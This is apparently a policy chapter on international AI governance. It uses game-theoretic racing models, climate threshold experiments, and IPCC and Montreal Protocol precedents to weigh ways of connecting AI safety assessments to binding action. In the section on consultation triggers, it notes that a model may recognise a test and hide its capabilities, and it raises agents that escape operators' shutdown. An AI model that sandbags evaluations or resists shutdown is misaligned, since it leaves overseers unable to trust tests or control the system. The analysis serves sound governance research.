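Two states, A and B, can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. A state that races gains 4, in its own units of wealth and power, but adds *q* to the probability of a disaster in which every state loses 20. These numbers are invented. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only A races, A expects 4 − 20*q* and B expects −20*q*. If both race, each expects 4 − 40*q*.

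In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's expected payoff and the second is B's. When *q* is 0.05, the payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| A races | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |

A is better off by 3 if it races, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race, and each expects 2.

When *q* is 0.15:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
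| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A races | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Racing still leaves A better off by 1 whatever B does, so both states race. But now each expects −2, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoners' dilemma. It arises because a racing state causes an expected loss of 3 to itself and 3 to its rival, but weighs only its own loss against the gain of 4.

When *q* is 0.25:

| | B holds back | B races |
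|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| A races | −1, −5 | −6, −6 |

Racing now costs A more than it gains, even if B is racing. Both hold back in their own interest and need no treaty.

A state races if 4 is more than 20*q*, or when *q* is below 0.2. If both states race, they both gain only if 4 is more than 40*q*, or when *q* is below 0.1. When *q* is between 0.1 and 0.2, each state races although both would be better off holding back.

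This middle band widens as more states race. If *n* states race, each expects 4 − 20*nq*, so they all gain only if *q* is below 4/(20*n*). The upper limit stays at 4/20 because each state still compares its gain of 4 with the 20*q* that its own racing adds to its expected loss.

| Racing states | Band in which all race and all would prefer that nobody did |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.04 to 0.2 |
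| 10 | 0.02 to 0.2 |

Only a few states host leading developers, so *n* may be small for AI. But a disaster would also hurt countries that never raced. If each of the 193 UN members would lose 20, the total expected loss from one state's racing exceeds that state's gain once *q* is above about 0.001. A country outside the race, such as Kenya, would then want the race to stop at a level of risk that both racers would accept.

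### When information is enough

Suppose that both governments think *q* is 0.05, and an assessment convinces them that it is 0.25. Both stop racing. Nobody has to check on them or threaten them, because each stops to protect itself.

Persuading one more government can also be enough to end a race. If the true *q* is 0.25 and only A knows it, A holds back and B races because it expects to gain 3. At the true *q*, the expected result is a loss of 1 for B and 5 for A. Once B accepts A's estimate, the race ends. A's own intelligence agency is unlikely to convince B, which is a good reason to give both governments one account that they can both trust.

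If the truth is 0.15, a better report shows the two governments that they are in a trap but doesn't stop either from racing. It is still useful, because each now knows that an agreement both would keep is worth 2 to it, which gives both a reason to negotiate one and pay for inspectors.

### What the example leaves out

The states' risks can't simply be added together, because ten states at a *q* of 0.15 would then give a 150% chance of disaster. If each state's race can cause the disaster independently, the second racer adds less risk than the first. With a *q* of 0.25, one racer brings a risk of 25% and two bring about 44%. The extra risk reduces the second racer's expected payoff by 3.75, which is less than its gain of 4, so a state that expects its rival to race will race too. A state that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back. Both outcomes are stable, and each state gets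 0 if both hold back and −4.75 if both race. Each government has to know what the other believes, so a public assessment can help even if it tells neither anything new about AI.

States also face this choice more than once. Suppose two states play the *q* = 0.15 game every year, and each promises to hold back until it catches the other racing, then race forever. A cheat gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. If a government values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, cheating brings no net gain as long as 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, so δ has to be at least one-third. Most governments are probably that patient. But if the cheat goes unnoticed for two years, δ has to be at least 0.58, and outsiders currently have no way to tell what a data centre is computing. The promise also fails to deter cheating if one successful year of racing would give a state a lead that nobody could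 close.

The example treats the states as equals and allows them only to race or stop. Real states differ in how much they could gain, and one with little chance of winning may prefer an agreement that the leader refuses. States can also lower *q* by spending money on making their systems safer, without slowing down much. Interests can also conflict within a state, as when a ministry wants to hold back while the developers it oversees lobby to go faster.

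### A danger at a known place

In the race, any extra activity adds some risk. Some dangers, however, lead to catastrophe only when activity passes a threshold. If everyone knows where the threshold is, a state about to cross it knows that doing so would bring the whole loss on itself at once. Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, concludes that in such a case "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

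*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains the change in incentives using the large emitters as an example. If avoiding the threshold takes cuts by both China and the United States, each has a reason to cut once it is confident that enough others will. The paper calls this a coordination game, where cooperating is in a player's own interest as long as enough others cooperate. The countries then need to trust each other to cut, and they can build that trust by talking.

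Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the idea in the laboratory. They reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that fear of a dangerous threshold made collective action to avoid it almost certain. Players coped well with not knowing how bad the damage would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

#### How much uncertainty is too much

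Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how small the uncertainty has to be. 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five versions of the game. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and give them to the group. Every chip given paid each player €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15.

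In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips, and everyone knew it. Each player went home with €32.50 if everyone gave 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody gave anything. In the other four versions, the threshold lay somewhere in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked the value at the end. Players first proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge of how much they would contribute.

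In theory, behaviour should change sharply once the range of possible thresholds exceeds a certain width. An expensive chip costs a player €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, and the group has reached that range, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*, so it is worth €15/*R* to the player who buys it. That covers the net cost only if *R* is no more than about 15.8. The group as a whole gains from the chip in every version, because ten people share the protection.

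| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with a probability of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one group lowered its risk by 7% | 18% |

The results fit the prediction closely. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to make every group fail, although the average threshold was the same. In a questionnaire after the game, players facing a narrow range said they had mostly used pledges to signal what they would give, while those facing a wide range said they had mostly used them to get others to give more. A government that hears a rival promise restraint must likewise judge whether the rival is signaling what it will do or trying to get others to hold back.

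Even when groups know the threshold, they sometimes fail to reach it. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a similar game online in groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens and could contribute over ten rounds, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of what it had left. Every group reached a known threshold of half its tokens, but only 64% reached a known threshold of three-quarters. When groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 tokens, 28% reached the midpoint of 150.

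They also told some groups halfway through that the danger was closer than they had thought. Those groups gave much more in the second half, but only 28% to 36% of them reached the new midpoint, no clear improvement over groups that had faced the wide uncertainty from the start. Hurlstone and colleagues caution that nobody can match the game's numbers to the actual costs of climate policy, and the same is true for AI.

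#### What this means for an assessment of AI

The Report can't say where a threshold for AI might be, or even how dangerous a model must be before mandatory safeguards are warranted. Climate scientists can at least express their uncertainty as a range on an agreed scale. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that polar ice sheets once tipped at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. The width of that range is about 44% of its midpoint, compared with roughly 10% at the dividing line in their experiment, and today's concentration is already within the range. For AI, nobody has agreed on what to measure. It could be the length of task a model can do alone, its skill at hacking, or the number of copies running without supervision.

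The race and the threshold are closely related. Suppose the danger is at one of *R* further steps in capability, all equally likely, and a state gains 4 from each step it takes. Then *q* for the next step is 1/*R*. If experts can narrow the danger to the next four steps, *q* is 0.25 and no state takes the next one. If the danger could be at any of the next eight, *q* is 0.125, which is in the range where each state continues although both would rather stop. After three safe steps, five possible places remain, so *q* has risen to 0.2 and a government that looks only one step ahead no longer gains by continuing. By then the states have already taken a three-in-eight chance of disaster.

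Research on where a danger begins may be worth more to a government than research on its exact size. The Report could put questions about where dangers begin at the top of its list of evidence gaps. One such question is what combination of skills and access an AI agent would need before its operators could no longer shut it down.

People cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to experimental evidence cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. But *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action or set goals, and that talking about them confuses limits governments have chosen with properties of the climate.

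That distinction matters for AI because governments could choose a limit without waiting for science to find one. They might agree that no developer will train a model further once it can copy itself to outside computers in a standard test. Everybody would then know where the limit is. But crossing a chosen limit isn't necessarily dangerous, so a state may cross it and collect its gain of 4 unless other states can impose a penalty.

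### Experts and what states want

So far the gain of 4 and the loss of 20 have been fixed, so an assessment could only change what governments believe about *q*. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *International Organization*, proposed that experts can also affect what states think their interests are. For example, if a government came to count its rival's loss too, its expected loss from racing at a *q* of 0.15 would be 6, more than the gain of 4, and it would hold back.

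Haas called the experts who can do this an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They can come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about causes, and standards for judging evidence. They also share a practical project, which they presumably pursue because they think it will make people better off.

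Experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. A minister who faces an unfamiliar technical problem doesn't know what her country should want, so she asks people who understand it. They explain what causes what and which features of the problem matter, and she either works out her country's interests from their explanation or adopts their view of those interests. Some of the experts take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes routine. If the same network of experts advises several governments, those governments start to want compatible things.

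*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) reviews the cases that Haas and his colleagues collected. In one, specialists convinced governments to include services in world trade talks, although the governments had seen this as risky and had not discussed services as trade. In another, American arms control experts helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The second case is more encouraging for AI because the two superpowers were rivals and the experts were at first in only one of them.

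Haas himself set a limit to the theory. Drawing on earlier work and a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, he concluded that experts influence the form of a policy, but that the distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow the experts.

#### The critics

David Toke and Ronald Krebs think the theory overstates what experts achieve, because other people compete for ministers' attention and may be more convincing. Toke adds that governments may be better than scientists at handling a crisis. Krebs suspects that experts sometimes pursue their own careers or their country's strategic interests. James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, and Claire Dunlop argue that experts need political allies and end up bargaining like everyone else.

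In *Epistemic Communities*, a reply to Toke, Dunlop agrees that the experts' relations with other groups are a problem for the theory. She rejects his charge that the theory treats experts or their knowledge as inherently superior, which she says comes from misreading the theory's philosophical origins. But she thinks Haas left it unclear which of the shared beliefs matters most.

Cross treats influence as a matter of degree. She argues that researchers should first establish how hard it was to persuade the government, which is harder when the change is expensive or rival experts disagree. They can then trace what the experts contributed. Studies she summarises suggest that experts do best when they can reach top decision-makers, join a debate early, have respected quantitative data, and study natural rather than social systems. She herself hypothesises that a cohesive group is more persuasive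 than a divided one.

The Report's contributors meet some of these conditions, since they have access to governments and the debate is young. But they don't share one view of what causes the danger, since the senior advisers include both Hinton and Narayanan. They also have no common policy project, because the mandate forbids recommendations. If Cross is right, this variety of views makes the Report less able to change what governments want, though it also keeps the Report from looking like the work of one camp. Social ties may make up for part of this, because Cross thinks a group with strong ties can overcome disagreements about substance.

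### What the IPCC changed

Climate change is the best test of all this, because governments have had a shared assessment since 1990.

In its first report, published that August, the IPCC calculated that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would take an immediate cut of more than 60% in emissions from human activity. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations in December, and governments adopted the climate convention in May 1992. In it, they took up the idea of stabilising concentrations and set the goal of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they didn't define what level was dangerous. They asked rich countries only to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000.

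The IPCC's influence is easier to see in the Paris Agreement of 2015. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) describes the IPCC's assessments as the scientific foundation of that agreement. In 2013, the IPCC reported that warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, so warming stops only when net emissions fall to about zero. The agreement reflects this finding in its goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century. The aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C, however, owed much to pressure from small island states, and governments asked the IPCC to study it afterwards.

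The assessments gave governments a common goal and a common way to count emissions. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry still rose by roughly two-thirds, from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2024. Growth has slowed, from around 2% a year in the decade before the Paris Agreement to less than 1% a year since.

#### Knowledge or enforcement

Emissions might have risen faster without the IPCC, so the increase doesn't prove that it failed. Ignorance in governments isn't a good explanation for the increase either, since governments approved the IPCC's summaries line by line and then made pledges in Paris that were too small for the goal they had just set. They behaved like the two states at a *q* of 0.15, which understand the danger and race anyway.

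The climate agreements had few ways to make countries comply. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets, and a country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts later. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave. Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own pledge, and the committee that oversees compliance can't punish anyone. Barrett and Dannenberg contrast this with the Montreal Protocol, which uses trade restrictions for enforcement.

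A lack of enforcement may not be the whole explanation, however. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in a 2020 article that governments rarely base their climate policies on what other countries do. In their view, climate policy depends mainly on conflicts at home between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, such as coal companies. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, though no international body could have forced it to. Its own law sets binding carbon budgets, but it also had cheap gas to replace coal, and some of its heavy industry moved abroad.

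Under both explanations, knowledge can still play an indirect role. Governments that accepted climate science subsidized early solar power, above all Germany, which guaranteed prices for it. The industry grew, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Cheap solar power lowers the cost of cutting emissions, even for countries that never cared much about the climate. The equivalent in the race between two states would be to reduce the gain from racing from 4 to 2. At a *q* of 0.15, a state would then expect to lose 3 by racing and gain only 2, so it would hold back without any treaty.

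The UN Environment Programme projected that greenhouse gas emissions would rise 16% by 2030 under the policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and 3% under those in place by 2023. The assessments deserve part of the credit for this change, but nobody can say how much, because cheaper technology and worries about air pollution and imported fuel also contributed.

For AI, the equivalent of cheap solar power would be safety methods that take developers little time and barely reduce performance. A government persuaded by the Report could fund them without waiting for its rivals, and every other country could use them. This is probably the best that a shared assessment can do in the middle band without an enforceable agreement.

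### Could a shared picture make the race worse?

An accurate assessment of what AI can do may leave states worse off, because it also shows them what they could do with it. Suppose that two governments correctly believe *q* to be 0.25 and hold back. They then learn from an accurate new assessment that racing would bring a gain of 6 rather than 4. Racing now leaves each better off by 1 whatever the other does, so both race, and each expects −4 instead of 0.

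This worry is more serious for AI than it was for climate change, because some governments want more capable AI, whereas none wanted rising sea levels. Pouget and colleagues consider AI more entangled in geopolitical tensions and national strategic interests than climate change is, and they name China and France among the powers that want to build up their own AI industries. The American export controls on Mythos 5 in June 2026 reflected such interests.

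Haas warns that shared beliefs can have serious unanticipated consequences even when the people who hold them mean well, and cites Stephen Van Evera's work on the origins of the First World War. Van Evera found that the European powers widely believed that attacking first gave an advantage, so each had a reason to mobilise before its neighbours. Trench warfare soon showed that this belief was false, so the example illustrates the danger of shared errors more than of shared knowledge.

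The main reply is that governments will hear about powerful AI whether or not anyone assesses it. Companies advertise their models' abilities, and a government that learns about them from advertisements and spies may overestimate its rival. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. An accurate shared count would have removed a false reason to race, but it might not have stopped the race, because the United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles after seeing the photographs.

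An assessment also reports dangers, which can offset the appeal of the gain. If the two governments learn both that racing brings 6 and that *q* is 0.35, each faces an expected loss of 7 from racing, and both hold back. The result depends on which finding they believe more. Skill at hacking is a danger to the victims but an advantage to the state that has it first, so evidence of it tends to raise the perceived gain. Loss of control would hurt the state that built the system along with everyone else, so evidence of it raises *q*. In the Report's 2026 edition, the evidence on hacking is strong, while the evidence on loss of control is still disputed. A government that acts only on well-established findings would therefore have a clearer picture of the gains from racing than of the possible losses.

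## Connecting the assessment to bodies that can act

No government has to do anything when a new edition of the Report comes out. By contrast, governments have set up a process to protect the ozone layer in which a scientific assessment leads within months to binding cuts in harmful chemicals across nearly every country.

### From assessment to binding cuts on ozone

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Its parties, the governments that have joined, can tighten those limits in four steps:

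1. At least every four years, the parties review their controls. Beforehand they convene panels of experts, who report on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
2. A party that wants tighter controls on a listed chemical proposes an "adjustment". The secretariat sends it to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they represent a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
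4. Six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

Adding a new chemical to the list is much slower. It takes an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. By September 2007, only 132 of the 191 parties had ratified a 1999 amendment, according to *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), a record of that year's meeting by the think tank IISD. DeSombre (2000) writes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that many of the most dramatic cuts have come through adjustments instead. Rich countries at first had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996.

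The 2007 meeting adopted an adjustment on HCFCs, chemicals that industry had used as a milder replacement for CFCs. The technology panel recommended a faster phase-out, and nine countries submitted six proposals. A closed group then bargained from Tuesday to Friday, mostly over money and dates. The United States wanted to measure developing countries' cuts from their 2008–2009 levels, while many of those countries preferred later years. Kuwait thought a faster phase-out unrealistic while Asian cities were growing so quickly. On Friday evening the parties agreed on a later baseline in exchange for larger cuts. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* gives the result:

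| By | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Cut of 75% | No limit yet |
| 2013 | | Freeze at the average of 2009 and 2010 |
| 2015 | Cut of 90% | Cut of 10% |
| 2020 | Phase-out, with 0.5% left for servicing equipment until 2030 | Cut of 35% |
| 2025 | | Cut of 67.5% |
| 2030 | | Phase-out, with an average of 2.5% a year left for servicing until 2040 |

Both groups would finish ten years earlier than under the old schedule, and the parties agreed to provide "stable and sufficient" funding for the developing countries' extra costs. The adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008 (IISD, 2008), less than eight months after the meeting. But it could only tighten controls that a government had already accepted, and 13 parties had not yet ratified the 1992 amendment that first brought HCFCs under the Protocol.

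### Does AI share the conditions?

The ozone negotiators were dealing with a concentrated industry. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* points out that few companies made CFCs and that DuPont alone made a quarter of the world's supply. Once DuPont accepted a phase-out, the rest of the industry could follow. Frontier AI is concentrated too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China has about 15%. A rule that both countries accepted would therefore cover most frontier development, but the two are rivals, and anyone can run the open-weight models that companies release.

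Substitutes probably mattered more than the number of producers. Some of the main CFC producers also developed the replacements, so a ban created a market for their new products. DeSombre adds that American firms expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. If a government forbids a developer from training a more capable model, the developer has no comparable product to sell instead. California's SB 53 is also unlikely to make developers lobby for the same rule abroad, because its disclosure requirements are a small burden.

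The Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons from these countries from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. According to the International Science Council, these restrictions brought in more countries and prevented free-riding. Governments could restrict trade in AI chips, which customs officers can stop at a border, but models are harder to stop because they can be sent as files. A ban also works only if outsiders need what the members sell. If the United States stayed out, a ban would cut members off from most of the world's AI computing power.

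Developing countries also got ten extra years and a fund to cover their costs, with more than $2 billion pledged to the fund by 2007. They phased out CFCs and halons by 2010. A similar bargain might attract countries to an AI agreement. In the consultations before the UN's meeting on AI governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

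A country's use of a chemical is also much easier to measure. A party's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports. Each party multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential and adds up the results, so governments can negotiate over one number. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits part of the Protocol's success to this kind of clearly defined scope. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used to train a model, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model can do.

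Scientific certainty helped the ozone negotiations less than people often assume. DeSombre stresses that the negotiators acted before anyone had seen environmental damage from ozone loss, though she thinks the uncertainty was easier to resolve than in comparable problems. The ozone case is therefore a good argument against waiting for complete proof, but it doesn't show that an AI treaty would be as cheap or as easy to check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that AI also moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

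### What goes with influence

In a UN University comparison of scientific bodies published in December 2025, Velasco and colleagues argue that negotiators take up findings more readily when the UN General Assembly has created the body, that a stable budget keeps its work going, and that experts are more credible when a separate body regulates. The UN committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, has all three features. It has no power to regulate, and the International Atomic Energy Agency draws on its findings when it sets standards.

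These judgements are based on cases, without a measure of influence, and not all the cases fit. For example, the IPCC may be the most influential body in the comparison, but two UN agencies founded it and it depends partly on voluntary contributions. The lead author heads AI policy at a UN office, so her preference for a General Assembly mandate needs a second opinion.

One failure in the comparison is an international assessment of agriculture that more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008. The final reports criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected them. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policies, which would be at least as strong in AI.

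The best-supported feature is the separation of assessment from regulation, because the ozone panels also have it. They advise the parties, who make the decisions. The Report and the UN Panel are equally separate from regulation. But findings from the radiation committee and the ozone panels go to bodies that can turn them into rules, and AI has no such body.

### Who could receive a finding in December 2026

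The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership. All 193 member states could take part in its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the UN Panel presented its report. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share experience, and it can't impose rules. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised growth and adoption. The UN Panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. No session is scheduled to discuss findings published after that.

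Tanner and colleagues report that one of the UN Panel's planned briefs will cover how well governance instruments work, a subject the Report has mostly left out. Such a brief would give the New York session something more practical to discuss.

The network of national AI safety and security institutes has more technical skill. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) mentions the network's joint tests of frontier models. The members can compare results and agree on methods, but they can't order a developer to change anything. Each institute depends on its own government for any power to act.

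The US–China dialogue brings together the two governments with the most power over frontier AI. In September 2026, they announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in addition to the channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. The statements are nearly identical apart from a dispute over what to call the technology, and neither mentions decisions. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked how the governments would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end. There is no public sign that they have settled either question.

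According to the US Treasury secretary, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this isn't in any written statement from the talks, and that President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". An unwritten understanding is hard to connect to a later finding because outsiders can't tell what either side promised.

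China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. No Western country has joined, and speakers at a forum co-hosted by Brookings saw no clear commitments in it.

### Four designs and one finding

AISI's result of 1 December 2026, in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network in every attempt, can serve as an example. Suppose governments had earlier defined a cyber threshold. A model crosses it if it takes over such a network without human help in at least half its attempts and an institute in a second country gets the same result. Suppose also that a second country's institute repeats AISI's result, and that the UN Panel publishes the finding on 1 January 2027.

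Present arrangements would require very little action. The Dialogue wouldn't meet until May. Members of the institute network could run more tests. Washington and Beijing could use their new channel, but neither has said that a test result counts as an incident. Individual governments could act under their own laws, as the United States did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

#### A duty to reply in public

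Governments could promise to answer major findings within a fixed time. American law already sets such a deadline for transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't regulate, and the Secretary of Transportation must answer each of its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. If an assessment makes no recommendations, governments would instead need to answer standard questions about each major finding: whether they accept it, which part they dispute if they don't, what they will do, and by when.

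Each government could agree on its own, and its parliament could make its commitment binding. The countries that nominate members to the Report's Expert Advisory Panel could start without the United States or China.

Under this design, the answers to the cyber finding would be due on 1 April 2027, in time for the New York session. Britain might accept the finding and point to its existing advice to companies. Another government might object that nobody was defending the simulated network. Kenya might accept the finding and ask for help in protecting its banks. GPT-6.2 Astra would stay on the market unless somebody separately decided to restrict it.

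Many ministries would send polite answers that commit them to nothing, but even a short answer to the first question would show other governments whether the responding government believes the finding. A refusal to answer would also be informative. The questions should separate belief from action. Otherwise, a minister who has to defend doing nothing may dispute a finding that she privately accepts. She should be able to write that she accepts it but considers the available measures too expensive.

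#### Indicators that trigger consultation

Governments could agree that when an indicator passes a certain level, they will meet within, say, 14 days. European states have a similar rule for troop movements in the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency. A state worried about unusual military activity can demand an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022 over the Russian build-up. Russia didn't answer and invaded later that month. Such a rule can't force a government to explain itself, but it can show when one refuses.

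Only the participating governments would have to consent. The United States and China could add such a trigger to their September agreement without a treaty, and it would commit them to talk without imposing regulations on anyone.

AI tests make poor alarms, however. A model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, or a government may keep a worrying result to itself. In the United States, the process for deciding which frontier models an executive order of June 2026 covers is classified. Using several tests reduces the problem. Take three invented tests, each with a 60% chance of detecting a real crossing in time and a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year. If their errors are independent, the results are:

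| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of detecting a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 94% | 27% |
| At least two tests | 65% | 3% |
| All three tests | 22% | 0.1% |

A false alarm about every four years is acceptable if it only sends some officials on an unnecessary trip, so the most sensitive rule can trigger consultation. Real tests would perform worse than these figures, because a model that recognises one test as a test may well recognise the others.

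After the cyber finding, American and Chinese officials would meet by 15 January. They could exchange warnings for hospitals and power companies and agree on how to tell a runaway agent from a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other during an incident like the summer's break-ins. Each side could also ask whether the other's unreleased models had crossed the same threshold, but it could not check the answer.

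#### Measures agreed in advance

The third design also sets the response in advance, as some developers' safety frameworks already do voluntarily. Governments might agree, for example, that once a model crosses the cyber threshold, its developer must protect the model's weights more strictly and may give only approved defenders access without the usual safeguards. The access restriction would end after 60 days unless governments renewed it.

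Every government with a frontier developer would have to consent to the measure and have the legal power to carry it out. Britain would probably need new legislation. The American order of June expressly rules out compulsory licensing, although the Commerce Department used export controls instead that month. A general rule would be more legally secure if Congress passed it.

Critics can fairly object that governments would be choosing a remedy before they understood the danger. A restriction that stops attackers from using a model may also stop defenders who need it. The automatic end date limits the damage from a bad choice. Governments could also require at least two tests to agree before the measure applied. In the invented example, this cuts false alarms from 27% to 3% a year, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real crossing to 65%.

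An agreement should also be easier to reach before anyone knows whose model will cross the threshold first. This argument is weaker for AI because most of the leading developers are American, so the US government can guess whom the restriction would affect.

A more serious problem is that developers and governments could avoid the measure by not testing. If only a failed test leads to a restriction, a developer has a reason to postpone the test. The agreement could address this by treating an untested model as if it had crossed the threshold, at least for models above a certain size.

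For the cyber finding, the restriction would apply in early January. But GPT-6 Astra, which had also solved the network, came out in September, almost three months before AISI published the results, so the restriction would have come too late to affect its release. The tests have to take place before a model comes out to be useful.

#### A panel written into a treaty

The most ambitious design is modeled on the Montreal Protocol. A treaty would list the activities it controls, such as releasing a model above the cyber threshold. An expert panel would report to the parties, who could vote to tighten the controls, and the result would bind them all.

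States would have to ratify such a treaty, which in the United States would normally take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that US ratification is unlikely soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Parties would also need to detect violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements, finds that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a formal verification system allowed violations. Governments rejected a proposed system partly out of concern for companies' secrets, and AI developers would raise the same concern. The comparison suggests that inspectors might need access to code and data centres.

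Agreeing on a voting rule would be difficult as well. Until 1990, the majority for an ozone adjustment had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. A similar rule based on computing power would give the United States a veto in an AI treaty, while under the double majority that replaced the ozone rule, the United States could be outvoted on rules for its own industry. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests a compromise in which leading AI countries get permanent seats or extra votes.

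The best reply is that governments can begin with much less. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties only to cooperate on research and take "appropriate" measures to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. DeSombre argues that this approach produced a stronger agreement, and produced it sooner, than waiting until governments could agree on serious cuts would have. An AI convention could start with shared tests and incident reports and add controls if the findings grew more worrying.

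Even then, a treaty on Montreal's timetable would respond slowly. If a party proposed tighter rules on the day the panel published the cyber finding, the parties could vote in July 2027 at the earliest, and the rules would bind them from about January 2028. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would be eight times as long by then. If the treaty didn't already cover hacking, the parties would need an amendment, which could take years. An AI treaty would need an emergency procedure for adopting temporary rules within weeks, and it should list broad types of capability from the start.

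### When findings trigger duties

A government has little reason to fight a finding that has no consequences for it. If a finding can take a product off the market, the developer and its government have reasons to fight over who sits on the panel, which test it uses and how it words the result. Attaching such consequences to findings may therefore make the assessment less honest.

The decision rule affects how easily this happens. Suppose a 40-member panel must agree unanimously to publish a finding, and each member independently has a 1% chance of blocking it. The panel will publish the finding 67% of the time. If the prospect of a restriction raises each member's chance of blocking to 5%, the panel will publish it only 13% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a little pressure on each member can stop a large panel from publishing. A panel that decides by majority and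 publishes dissents is much harder to block.

The ozone parties also reduced the pressure by not letting their experts' findings take effect automatically. A government has to propose an adjustment, and the parties have to adopt it. In 2007, most of the argument was therefore about money, dates and baselines, which are proper subjects for politicians. The technology panel could recommend a faster phase-out without deciding who would pay for it. This protection has a drawback for AI, since every extra decision takes time and gives an unwilling government another chance to delay.

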